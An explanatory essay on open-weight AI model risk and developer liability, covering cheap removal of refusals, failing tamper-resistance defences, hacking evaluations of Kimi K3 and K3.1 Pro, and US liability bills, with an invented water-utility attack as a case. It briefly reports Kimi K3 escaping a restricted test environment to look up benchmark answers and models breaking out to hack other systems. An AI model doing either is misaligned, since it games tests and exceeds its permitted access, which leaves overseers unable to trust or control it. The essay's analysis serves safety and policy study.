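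This makes testing before release much more valuable for an open-weight model. Suppose a new model has a one in ten chance of being unusually good at some kind of fraud, which would then cost its victims $1 million a month. The provider of a hosted model notices after two months and blocks it, so the expected loss is a tenth of $2 million, or $200,000. The developer of an open-weight model can't see the fraud or stop it. If it goes on for two years, the expected loss is a tenth of $24 million, or $2.4 million. A test that reliably reveals the problem in time to prevent it is worth twelve times as much for the open model. But the developer pays for the test, and most of the benefit goes to the people who would have been defrauded.

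Releasing a safer version later would help honest users who switch to it. The fraudsters would keep the copy that works.

### What it costs to remove a restraint

If a test shows that a model is dangerous, the developer can keep the weights private or try to add safeguards before releasing them. Safeguards on an open-weight model work only while removing them takes more money and effort than the result is worth to a malicious user.

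The cost of removing a model's refusals has to be high for everyone, because people can share a modified copy. Suppose the work costs $2,000, and a fraudster would earn only $500 more with the modified model. He won't do it himself, but if ten such fraudsters would each pay $300 for a copy, somebody can do the work once and make a $1,000 profit. Somebody else may do it for fun and give the modified model away.

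Tse and colleagues sort the people who might misuse a model into four groups, from ordinary users who rely on tools that others publish to organisations with as much money and expertise as a developer. They warn against judging each group separately, since an expert team can hand its work to ordinary users. Casper and colleagues say people have already made thousands of modified text models with the safeguards disabled. Using one of these models takes little more effort than downloading it.

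Researchers have tried to make restraints harder to remove, a property they call tamper resistance. Designers of these defences often report that a model withstands thousands of examples of hostile retraining. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, even the best have failed after several hundred steps of training. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, far less than a criminal could make from a single successful fraud. They aren't sure that anyone can make models resistant enough to matter.

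A developer can also publish a separate filter that screens users' prompts and the model's responses, but a malicious user can leave it off. More ambitious proposals would keep the model encrypted while it runs, so that nobody could use it without the developer's help. Existing encryption tools can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

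Most tests of a new model measure how it behaves as released. For an open-weight model, this gives only a lower limit on the danger, because an attacker can change the model before using it. OpenAI therefore gave gpt-oss extra training before release, as an attacker might, to make it as capable as OpenAI could in biology and hacking. It then compared this version with other open and closed models.

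*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) summarises the biology results. The larger gpt-oss model scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3, one of OpenAI's best hosted models at the time, on a test of practical know-how and troubleshooting experiments. Two open models from China, DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2, did about as well. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

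OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell below the company's threshold for high risk in biology and hacking. It concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little, if anything, to what open models could do in biology, and it released the weights.

This reasoning seems sound for a single release. If an attacker could already download Kimi K2 and get nearly the same help, keeping gpt-oss private would have protected few people. But the comparison doesn't show that releasing Kimi K2 was safe, and each new release raises the baseline for judging the next one. Suppose every developer will release a model that scores up to two points above the best existing open model. After ten releases, the best score may have risen by 20 points, although no developer accepted an increase of more than two. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically check the total increase.

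The test result also depends on how well OpenAI imitated an attacker. Its researchers had a deadline, while people who download the weights can work on them for years with better methods. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning whom Zhang cites, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can reveal that a system is dangerous but can't prove that it is safe. Zhang complains that developers often don't specify which attackers they have in mind. A test designed around a lone amateur working for a week could miss what a well-funded team would achieve in a year.

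OpenAI had its own reasons to do this work. It sells hosted models to companies and governments, and it could have lost customers if people had traced an attack to gpt-oss. It also had staff who already tested models for these dangers. A small developer with no hosted business has less to lose and would find the work harder.

### What other developers reported

Casper and colleagues looked at how common such work was. In October 2025 they identified the ten most downloaded organisations on Hugging Face that had released new general-purpose models that year. For each one's most downloaded new model, and any others that shared its documentation, they read what the developer had published about safeguards that matter for open weights.

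| Safeguard | Model families whose reports mentioned it (out of 10) |
|---|---|
| Choosing or filtering training data for safety | 6 |
| Testing the model after deliberate tampering | 1 |
| Training the model to resist tampering | 0 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 |
| Making copies and modified versions traceable | 0 |

OpenAI was the only developer that reported tampering tests. Of the six reports that covered training data, Alibaba's and Google's had no more than three sentences each about it, while IBM's had a whole section. Some of the six described data used to teach the model safe behaviour late in its training. Safety training at that stage is probably easier to undo than keeping dangerous material out from the start.

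These figures count only what developers reported doing. Casper and colleagues say that silence doesn't mean inaction. A company may have tested its model without mentioning it, or may have decided that the available methods weren't good enough to use. Companies also have a reason not to report their tests, since publishing a worrying result invites criticism, and a competitor that ran no tests has no such result to publish.

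Still, few of these companies are likely to have done expensive work on tamper resistance without announcing it. Users can compare models on coding or mathematics scores, and a safeguard that survives hostile retraining doesn't raise those scores. Casper and colleagues think developers have limited incentives to work on such safeguards, because the research may fail and even a success will stop only some attackers. They also point out that some large developers make outside testing harder through legal terms or technical obstacles.

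### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A model trained to refuse questions about a subject may still contain the information needed to answer them, and an attacker then only has to get the model to produce it. If filtering the training data kept the model from learning the subject, the attacker has to teach it, which takes suitable material and some expertise.

In 2025 a team including Kyle O'Brien, one of Casper's co-authors, tested this by removing material related to biological threats from a model's training data. The resulting model resisted thousands of steps of hostile retraining. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as the training, but it removed many harmless documents. Tse and colleagues report that models trained on filtered data have resisted this kind of attack far better than models that developers tried to fix after training, with no loss of performance on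 unrelated tasks.

Filtering training data is probably the best protection currently available for open weights, but it has serious limits. It seems to work when developers remove most of a scientific field. It works much less well for narrow topics or for general tendencies such as being abusive. OpenAI found that the filtering it tried on gpt-oss was ineffective. A filtered model can also use dangerous information it is given. O'Brien's group found that their model could still answer questions about biological threats when the prompt included the relevant text, and many models can now search the web for such text themselves.

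Filtering mistakes can also be expensive, because a developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that the filter missed something, and may then have to start again. Removing the knowledge after training would be more convenient, but the methods for this tend to leave it hidden and recoverable. Some researchers have shown, only on a small scale, that they can confine a dangerous ability to a separate part of the model, which the developer could leave out of the release.

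Hacking is an especially difficult case because much of the same knowledge serves both attack and defence. A programmer who repairs a flaw needs to understand how an attacker could use it. If a developer removed everything useful to an attacker, its model would probably be bad at writing secure code, and possibly at writing code in general. Moonshot tried a more limited version of this and published the result.

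### Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. In between, the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, examined the model and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July.

One test measured how well Kimi K3 could turn known flaws in V8, the software that runs websites' code in the Chrome browser, into working attacks. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for Z.AI's GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model a month earlier, and an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). The most serious outcome was running the model's own code on the target, which K3 did in none of the 41 tasks and the best models did in 20 on average.

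The other test simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average K3 reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Real companies are harder targets, since the simulated network had nobody defending it and alarms had no consequences. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended companies by itself once somebody had given it access to the network.

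K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. For the American models, the testers had to switch off safeguards that the public versions have. Judging by these tests, someone who wanted to use K3 for hacking wouldn't have needed to remove any safeguards.

Moonshot released the weights as planned, with a technical report and a custom licence, which the news summary *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* calls restrictive. Licence terms can matter a great deal to a company that wants to sell access to K3, because Moonshot can find it and sue. They do little to stop a criminal who is already breaking more serious laws. Tse and colleagues note that restrictions on use don't reliably carry over when people modify a model and upload it again.

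Moonshot had business reasons to publish K3's weights. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after the launch because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Publishing the weights let other companies run K3 on their own machines, so more people could use it than Moonshot could serve alone. Moonshot benefited from this wider use even if some of the new users were criminals.

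### What Moonshot removed from K3.1 Pro

Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on 23 October, again as a hosted service first, and released the weights in November. The model is K3 with much more training. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) reports that the model's ability to find and exploit flaws rose steadily during this training, and that Moonshot traced the rise to security text in the general training material and security tasks among those the model practised on. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

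Moonshot then measured the effect with its own test. The model received a program's source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to develop an attack that made the program run the attacker's code. The test used real flaws that researchers had recently found in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives scores for four models.

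| Model | Tasks solved in Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another open model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but it reversed only about a sixth of the increase in success rate since K3. An attacker who fails with one flaw can try another, so a model that succeeds eight times in ten is almost as useful to them as one that succeeds nine times in ten.

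The comparison with DeepSeek is more favourable to Moonshot. Without the removal, K3.1 Pro would have been clearly better at this than DeepSeek's model, but the released version was slightly worse. If the test is fair, the removal kept K3.1 Pro from setting a new record among these open models, and the release added less to what attackers could already get elsewhere.

Moonshot published the scores with and without the removal, which was unusual and helpful. However, Maier points out that its announcement gave no details about the training data or the amount of computing power, and that outsiders couldn't repeat its internal test. More importantly, neither Maier nor AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) mentions any test of how easily someone could train the missing skills back in, which OpenAI had tried to measure for gpt-oss. The 81% score is for the model before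 anyone has tried to improve it. The version that scored 90.5% shows that the same model can learn to do better, although an attacker might lack Moonshot's data and computing power.

The British institute tested K3.1 Pro after the weights came out. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that it matched Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than before. No open-weight model had previously reached this level, though neither model completed the institute's hardest network. K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and the testers didn't need to modify or trick it. Each successful attack cost about $42, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026).

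That price makes the model's size less reassuring. Retraining a model with nearly three trillion parameters is still expensive, but a criminal who can rent access to a copy that already does what he asks doesn't need to retrain it.

### Was it reasonable to release K3.1 Pro?

Moonshot explained its decision by saying that it tries not to publish the weights of a model that would be better at hacking than every existing model, AsiaOne reports. According to Maier, the company also said that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months.

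The British results are broadly consistent with this, because K3.1 Pro matched a model from June and Anthropic had since built stronger ones. AISI estimated in July that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, and it thinks that gap has roughly held. But the principle is about what models can do, not what criminals can get them to do, so a release can stay behind the frontier and still give attackers something new. Anthropic limits who can use Mythos 5 and watches for dangerous requests. A criminal whom Anthropic would have turned away in June could download a model of similar ability in November.

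Moonshot also argued that open weights help defenders, particularly those who maintain old code that nobody has reviewed for years. This is a strong argument. PHP's developers got access to an earlier Mythos model largely through personal contacts. A small project without such contacts can now use K3.1 Pro without asking anyone, and a company can run the model on its own machines without showing its code to an outside provider.

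Defenders who find a flaw still have to write a patch, which took PHP's developers ten weeks for one pair of flaws, and users have to install it, which will never happen on many old devices. An attacker can stop after finding one flaw that works. The release may well help defenders more than attackers in the long run, once defenders have used such models to clean up their code, but the people attacked in the meantime don't get that benefit. Moonshot could have reduced this problem by giving maintainers the model some months before everyone else.

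### Why Moonshot made the cut

Moonshot lost little by removing the data. Few customers choose a model for its ability to write attacks, and the company reported that K3.1 Pro nearly matched the best closed model on a test of ordinary coding. Moonshot's several weak motives for removing the data could therefore be enough without a very strong one.

Reputation was probably one of the incentives. In July, the British and American governments publicly reported that K3's safeguards didn't prevent hacking. Constantin adds that K3 drew more attention in August by escaping from a restricted test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. After that, a company that hopes to sell to foreign businesses would want to seem more careful.

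In July, an adviser to the US president accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model and of having access to Nvidia chips that the US doesn't allow China to buy, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Removing data about cyberattacks doesn't address either accusation, but it might have made harsher measures less likely at a time when Americans were arguing about whether to restrict open weights.

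Chinese policy could also have influenced Moonshot's decision to remove the data. AsiaOne reports that a week before the launch, China proposed to ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and to restrict exports of AI tools that help find vulnerabilities. An open release makes a model available abroad, so Moonshot would probably have wanted to know whether the rules covered its model. Moonshot must have removed the data before it finished training, so the published draft probably wasn't the cause, but the company may have heard earlier that such rules were coming.

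The remaining possibility is that people at Moonshot were worried about misuse. They published a score of 81%, which made the precaution look fairly weak, and a company that cared only about appearances could have announced the removal without any numbers. But K3.1 Pro refused nothing in the British tests. That is hard to explain if preventing misuse was the main aim, because even refusals that an expert can remove would have put off some casual users. Moonshot may have thought that refusals would mostly annoy people doing legitimate security work.

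Moonshot may have had all of these motives, and the published evidence can't show which ones it had. How much it gave up may be more informative than why it acted. Moonshot gave up little by taking the precaution, and the model remained very good at hacking. Nothing in the company's behaviour suggests that it would have accepted a large loss, such as a much weaker coding model or a long delay, to protect people who would never be its customers.

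### A framework for deciding what to release

The framework by Tse and colleagues, published in November 2026, is meant to set a common standard for such decisions. It comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise specialising in AI safety, and Z.AI, which develops the GLM models.

It asks developers to judge the worst version of a model that a capable attacker could make from the weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. It also sets a lower limit for open models than for hosted ones, since a level of ability that is tolerable behind a provider's controls may not be tolerable without them. A developer should consider where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do after modification, and how well society could cope with the harm. It then puts the model into one of three zones:

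- In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even after somebody has modified the model, and the developer can release the weights with normal documentation.
- In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict access or release the model in stages, for example to approved researchers first.
- In the red zone, the developer should suspend the release. If a model turns out to belong there after its release, other people have to limit the damage, because nobody can recall it.

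Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026. Approved security partners tested the model first, then more people got access to a hosted version, and Z.AI published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Its earlier model GLM-4.5 was one of the four in the 2025 survey whose reports mentioned none of the safeguards. The company seems to have become more careful within about a year, or at least more open about what it does.

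Staged release is attractive because it need not cost the developer much. While a model is available only as a hosted service, its developer faces no competition from other companies running the same weights. Moonshot initially offered both Kimi models this way, but for less than two weeks each time, and it announced in advance when the period would end. The British and American testers published their findings on K3 four days before the weights were released. AISI's results for K3.1 Pro came about a month after the weights, too late to affect the decision to release them. A longer first stage, with no fixed date for the second, would give outside testers a chance to change that decision.

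The framework's main weakness is that the developer chooses the zone. It has no scores or formula, so two honest people could disagree about whether K3.1 Pro belonged in the yellow zone or the red one, and a company with customers waiting has a strong incentive to choose the milder one. The framework is also voluntary. Tse and colleagues recommend independent audits for models that go beyond the best closed ones, but don't say who should pay for them or what should happen if a developer ignores the result.

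They also leave open who is responsible when someone modifies a released model and uses it to do harm. Until that is settled, a developer that skips the tests saves their full cost and can usually expect to pay the victims nothing.

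## Proposals to make developers liable for released weights

Legal scholars, campaigners and members of the US Congress have proposed making AI developers pay for some of the harm done with their models. They disagree about whether developers should pay only if they were careless, and about what should happen if someone else modified the model first.

### Whom to charge for the harm

If everyone involved could bargain easily, it would matter little whom the law held liable for a product's harms, because whoever was liable could pass the cost along in the price. If the provider of a hosted model must pay for the harm its customers do, and the average customer does $3 of harm a year, the provider can add $3 to the annual subscription. It can also look for the few customers who do most of the harm, and charge them more or turn them away.

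The developer of an open-weight model can do none of this. It doesn't know who its users are, and it usually has no price to raise because the download is free. The model's refusals and licence terms won't stop a determined criminal.

Say a million people download a model, and each of them gains $50 from it and does $3 of harm to others on average. Society is $47 million better off. But a developer that must pay for the harm owes $3 million and collects nothing from the downloads, so it will release the model only if doing so earns it at least $3 million in some other way, such as by attracting customers to its hosted service. This suggests that developers facing full liability would release weights openly only where harm to third parties is small. That would change if developers could make safeguards that cheap fine-tuning doesn't remove.

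The same arithmetic can also support liability. If the average user did $60 of harm, the release would make society $10 million poorer, but a developer that paid nothing for the harm would still publish if it expected to gain a few customers. Liability prevents some bad releases but also some good ones. Nobody has a reliable figure for the harm per download, so people who argue about liability are partly guessing which kind it would prevent more often.

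Licence disclaimers don't settle whether developers are liable for released weights, because a licence is an agreement with the user, and third parties never agreed to it. Legislators can also override such terms, as housing laws do with leases.

### An attack on a water company

An invented attack makes the proposals easier to compare. In January 2028 Tarn, an American company, publishes the weights of a model that it trained using more than 10²⁶ calculations. The model refuses to help with cyberattacks. A hobbyist removes the refusals by fine-tuning it and uploads the result. In June 2030 a gang uses the hobbyist's version to hack the water company of a large American city, making the tap water unsafe for four days. Nobody dies, but 300 people fall ill, including Ruth, who spends a week in hospital. Her neighbour Sam stays healthy but has to close his café and loses $8,000. The police never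 identify the gang.

Ruth may have a claim against the water company if it neglected its security. The proposals differ on whether Tarn owes her anything.

### Negligence, even for a gift

Choi, a law professor at the University of Colorado, argues in *Tainted Source Code* (2025) that people who give away code should be liable for it in the same way as people who give away food or blood. Choi points out that traditional judge-made law treats a harmful product the same whether it was sold or given away. Legislatures later gave donors limited protection. For example, a 1996 US law shields people who donate food in good faith unless they are grossly negligent or intend harm.

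Holding developers liable for what they release openly is an unusual position. Choi cites a review of legal scholarship on software liability in which no article supported holding open-source developers liable. Sharma would put the cost on companies that build open-source code into their products, and European law largely does so. Choi considers it impractical to make commercial sellers inspect everything they use, because of how people build and maintain software.

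Choi's own evidence suggests that suing open-source developers would often be impractical too. He cites figures showing that about 7 million of 11.8 million open-source projects have a single maintainer, and that only 11% are actively maintained. Many of these maintainers have little money to pay a victim, and an unpaid maintainer who fears a lawsuit can stop work on the project, leaving its users with nobody to patch it.

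The argument is stronger for AI models, whose developers are often companies that expect to profit from a release. Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, rejects the assumption that an "open source" label brings immunity from liability. He traces this assumption to a "discredited theory of charitable immunity", and argues that the public benefits of a release don't remove the usual reasons for requiring care. On this view, liability doesn't depend on whether a model's licence counts as open source. An exemption for openness would also give companies a reason to publish weights to escape liability.

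Under a negligence rule, Ruth would have to prove that Tarn failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused her illness. Tarn would have a good defence if it had retrained the model as an attacker might, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and found that the retrained model added little to what attackers could already do. If Tarn had run no such test, Ruth could easily argue that it was careless, but she would still have to show that more care would have prevented the attack. Tarn would probably reply that the gang could have used another model. It would have more trouble blaming the hobbyist who removed the model's refusals, because people do this so often that any developer should expect it.

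Sam would probably get no compensation. Choi explains that since the 1990s American courts have mostly left software harms to contract law, especially when nobody suffers a physical injury, and Sam has no contract with Tarn.

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, also favours negligence, partly because it accounts better for the benefits a risky activity brings to others. In the example of the million downloads, a court could consider what honest users would lose if the developer had kept the weights private. Strict liability would make the developer pay for the harm without counting those benefits.

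Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, would also make negligence easier to prove. If a model did something that would be a crime or a serious wrong for a person to do, victims could claim for economic or emotional harm and get their case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. It isn't clear that this would help Ruth and Sam, because the model began to do such things only after the hobbyist had changed it.

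Ramakrishnan also warns that liability discourages developers from investigating risks and disclosing them. For example, Moonshot published a test in which Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81% of hacking tasks. In a lawsuit over an attack, that figure could be the victim's best evidence that Moonshot knew what it was releasing. A cautious lawyer might advise the next developer not to run the test, or at least not to record the result. Ramakrishnan therefore wants the government or independent experts to check developers' work before harm occurs, and he doesn't think changing the liability rules could replace these checks.

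### Strict liability for catastrophes

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published two model bills, which are drafts that any US state could adopt. The stricter one, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, would make developers of the most powerful models pay for catastrophic harm whether or not they were careless, as the law already does for people who use explosives. The institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), argues that victims can't prove carelessness because they can't get the evidence held inside the companies' laboratories.

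A harm is catastrophic under this bill if it involves at least one of the following:

- the deaths of 100 or more people
- serious injury or illness for 500 or more people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage.

A developer that releases weights would be liable for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe within five years of the release, including one that involves a model derived from those weights. The hobbyist's changes would therefore not protect Tarn from liability. Tarn would also struggle to argue that the attack was unforeseeable, because it had trained the model to refuse such requests.

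The attack made 300 people ill and killed nobody, so it falls short of the thresholds for deaths and injuries. But cutting off safe water to a large city for four days probably counts as disrupting critical infrastructure, so Ruth could win without proving that Tarn did anything wrong. Sam might win too, because the bill covers "all catastrophic harm" and doesn't exclude lost income, though a court would have to decide how broadly to read that phrase.

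If the gang had used the same model to steal $10,000 from each of 5,000 people, the victims would get nothing under this bill. It would not cover sexual deepfakes either. The best-documented harms from open models affect people one at a time and would rarely reach these thresholds. The bill could still give developers a strong reason to prevent rare disasters, which is its stated aim.

A legislature would need to clarify whether the bill's clause on open weights replaces its general rule or adds to it. The general rule makes a developer liable for all catastrophic harm its model causes, with no time limit based on the release date. The clause on open weights mentions only foreseeable harm and sets a five-year limit. If the clause replaces the general rule, the bill is more lenient towards open models than hosted ones. If it adds to the general rule, the five-year limit may not protect any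 developer.

The bill makes all large developers in a harmful model's "chain of development" liable, including the developer of a base model from which someone distilled the harmful one, meaning they trained it on the base model's outputs. If Moonshot made Kimi K3 partly by distilling Anthropic's Fable model, as an adviser to the US president alleged, victims of an attack using K3 might try to sue Anthropic, which had no part in the decision to release K3. The bill would allow Anthropic to argue that its contribution was too remote, but it might have to go to court to establish this.

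The five-year period is a reasonable compromise. A gang in 2033 would probably prefer a newer model to Tarn's, but an unusually dangerous model could stay popular for longer than five years. Offenders were still using Stable Diffusion 1.5 more than two years after its release because its successors were less useful to them.

### Treating a model as a defective product

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026) covers smaller harms. It would classify powerful AI models as products and their developers as manufacturers. Ruth would have to prove that Tarn's model was defective and that the defect caused her illness, but the number of other victims wouldn't matter.

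A court deciding whether a model was defective would consider factors including how well the developer tested it, whether its safeguards were reasonably robust against removal by fine-tuning, and whether the developer monitored the model after release and could update or withdraw it. A developer of open weights can test the model, but it can't monitor or withdraw other people's copies, and no one has yet made refusals that reliably survive determined retraining. Courts would have to take the state of the art into account, but a developer that followed it could still be liable. Victims could therefore argue that almost any powerful open-weight model is defective.

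A developer could avoid liability by proving that a third party had "substantially altered" the model and that this caused the harm. But routine fine-tuning doesn't count as substantial alteration, and neither does any change the developer should have known its release would make possible. Removing refusals is such a change, so this exception probably wouldn't help Tarn.

The bill also requires developers to keep records for six years, including logs of how the model behaved. If a developer can't produce these records, the court may assume they would have counted against it. This makes sense for a hosted model, whose provider could delete embarrassing logs. But Tarn never had logs of the gang's copy, and the bill should make clear that a court shouldn't hold the missing logs against it.

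Finally, the bill would apply to any harm that happens after it takes effect, however old the model is. This would help people harmed by models that are already public, but it couldn't make those releases safer.

### Bills in Congress

The most ambitious proposal in Congress is the SAFE AI Act. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline in November 2026, and Targeted News Service carried their announcement of a full discussion draft on 2 December. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used or released them. The Commerce Secretary could block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

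The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This seems to fit accidents better than crimes. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs complaining that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". If an engineer asked Tarn's model to tidy up some files and it broke into the water company instead, Ruth would have a claim. But the gang wanted the model to attack the water company, so a court could call the attack unintended only by looking at what Tarn wanted. It is also unclear whether Tarn would still be responsible after the hobbyist's changes.

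For open weights, the power to block a release may therefore matter more than the liability rule, because it would apply before anyone could copy the model. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the measures would start only 18 months after the bill passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028, six months after Tarn's release.

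Two other proposals deal mainly with the right to sue. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan has drafted the CLAIM Act, which would clarify when developers are liable for harm that their AI agents cause and lower the barriers to lawsuits by third parties. The AI LEAD Act, which two senators introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025). Its definition of a developer includes anyone who substantially modifies a product (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*). The hobbyist might therefore count as a developer, but Ruth would have to find him, and he probably couldn't pay 300 hospital bills.

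### If the developer is bankrupt or abroad

A right to compensation is worth little if the developer can't pay or no court can make it pay. The table shows what Ruth could expect under four of the rules.

| Rule | Tarn is American and has money | Tarn is bankrupt | Tarn is abroad with no US assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Tarn pays if Ruth proves carelessness and its effect | Little or nothing | A judgment she may be unable to collect |
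| Catastrophic harm bill | Tarn probably pays | Other large developers in the chain may pay | Other large developers in the chain may pay |
| Product liability bill | Tarn pays if the model was defective | A hosting site or another company in the chain may pay | A hosting site or another company in the chain may pay |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Probably nothing | Probably nothing | Probably nothing |

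Both of the Future of Life Institute's bills use joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the full amount from any liable party and leaves the parties to divide the cost among themselves. The catastrophic harm bill applies this only to large developers. If Tarn had trained its model from scratch, there might be nobody else to pay. The product liability bill also covers distributors, including businesses that host models, if they contributed closely enough to the harm, so Ruth might be able to sue the site that offered the hobbyist's version.

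Making hosting sites liable as well would give them a strong reason to remove dangerous models. But a site with two million models can't examine each one as closely as its developer can, and it might remove anything that looked risky. The deepfake models that Civitai banned soon turned up elsewhere, so the effect on determined criminals could be small.

The AI LEAD Act handles insolvency differently. A company that uses or operates an AI system can ask a court to drop the claim against it if the developer is available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). If the developer is bankrupt, that company has to stay in the case. This would help someone injured by a delivery company's AI system, but not Ruth, because the gang was operating the model.

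The prospect of bankruptcy also weakens a developer's reason to be careful, because a developer cannot lose more than it has. As a rough illustration, suppose Tarn is worth $500 million and its model could contribute to a disaster costing $10 billion. By the formula from the first section, Tarn would spend about $0.7 million on prevention, whereas a company that could pay for the whole disaster would spend about $3.2 million.

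Compulsory insurance could correct this. An insurer would examine the model before release and charge one premium for the next five years, so the developer would face the expected cost while it can still decide not to publish. Neither of the Future of Life Institute's bills requires insurance. Insurers might charge very high premiums at first because they have almost no past losses to base a price on.

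Liability is harder to enforce against a foreign developer. The catastrophic harm bill applies if a resident of the state suffers the harm, wherever the developer is. An American court may be able to seize income from a foreign company that sells its hosted model to Americans, but a company that only publishes weights may have no assets in the country. The EU makes importers of foreign products liable, but someone who downloads a free file hasn't bought it from an importer.

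### The dispute over open weights

The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 made this a political dispute. US officials had considered measures that could restrict American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia organised an open letter defending open weights, which more than 250 organisations had signed by September, according to *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026).

The signatories argue that open weights let many organisations build on advanced models, which creates competition, lowers prices and spreads the benefits of AI more widely. Customers can control their own data, adapt a model to their needs and avoid depending on a single provider. The letter also argues that open weights can contribute to security. It asks governments to address real dangers with targeted measures rather than sweeping restrictions.

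These benefits are real, and most of them, like the $50 in the earlier example, go to people who pay the developer nothing. A liability rule that ignores them will stop some releases that would do more good than harm. Nvidia also gains when more people run models on their own machines, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, argues that if the United States restricts open-weight models, people will build on other countries' models. He compares open-weight models to Linux, which became part of the internet's foundations, and expects people to build the next generation of tools on whichever open models are available. The same objection applies to liability. A rule that can be enforced against Tarn but not against a similar company abroad may move the release to another country without making Ruth any safer.

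OpenAI and Google signed within days of the original signatories, but Anthropic did not. After critics accused the company of wanting a ban, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a statement denying it. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and supported mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed.

Masnick wasn't persuaded, noting that Anthropic had never released open-weight models. In his headline, he accused it of wanting to ban "everything that makes them good". Anthropic sells hosted models that compete with free ones, which is a good reason to examine its proposals carefully. But requiring tests is much milder than a ban, and OpenAI had tested gpt-oss voluntarily.

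The critics' worry makes more sense in light of what a model might have to do to pass a mandatory test. A rule that requires developers to be able to shut a model down could apply equally to open and hosted models, yet open ones could not meet it. If the test measures only how much a model can help an attacker after modification, an open-weight model can pass if it doesn't help much. Disputes about mandatory testing are therefore largely about what happens to models that do badly.

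### Should responsibility follow control?

Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source website software Drupal, offers a more detailed defence of open weights in *Responsibility follows control*, published on his site dri.es. He argues that each party should answer for the decisions it controls. The developer decides how to train and test a model and whether to release it. A hosting site decides which files to check. A company that builds a product with the model decides what the model can access and which actions need a person's approval. He holds users responsible for deliberate misuse.

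Buytaert compares this to road safety. Manufacturers certify that their cars meet safety standards, drivers need a licence, and in many American states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone. He would let a government block a model's release only with clear evidence that the release would make a catastrophe much easier to cause and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. In July he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model was that dangerous, but he thought one eventually would be.

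This is a sensible way to divide responsibility when a product fails. If the heater company in the earlier example lets a model change the temperature without any limit, the company is obviously to blame. The approach works less well for the attack on the water company. The gang controlled the misuse, but nobody can find them, and the hobbyist is probably unknown too. Tarn was the last party within a court's reach to make a decision, apart from any hosting site and whoever ran the water company's defences.

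The comparison to a bar also has a problem. A bartender can see that a customer is drunk. Tarn couldn't see the gang using its model, but only because it had chosen to publish the weights. If responsibility depended only on control, a developer could reduce its responsibility by giving control away. Buytaert partly answers this by counting the release itself as a decision the developer controls. A negligence rule like Choi's would fit Buytaert's principle well, since liability would depend on whether that decision was careful.

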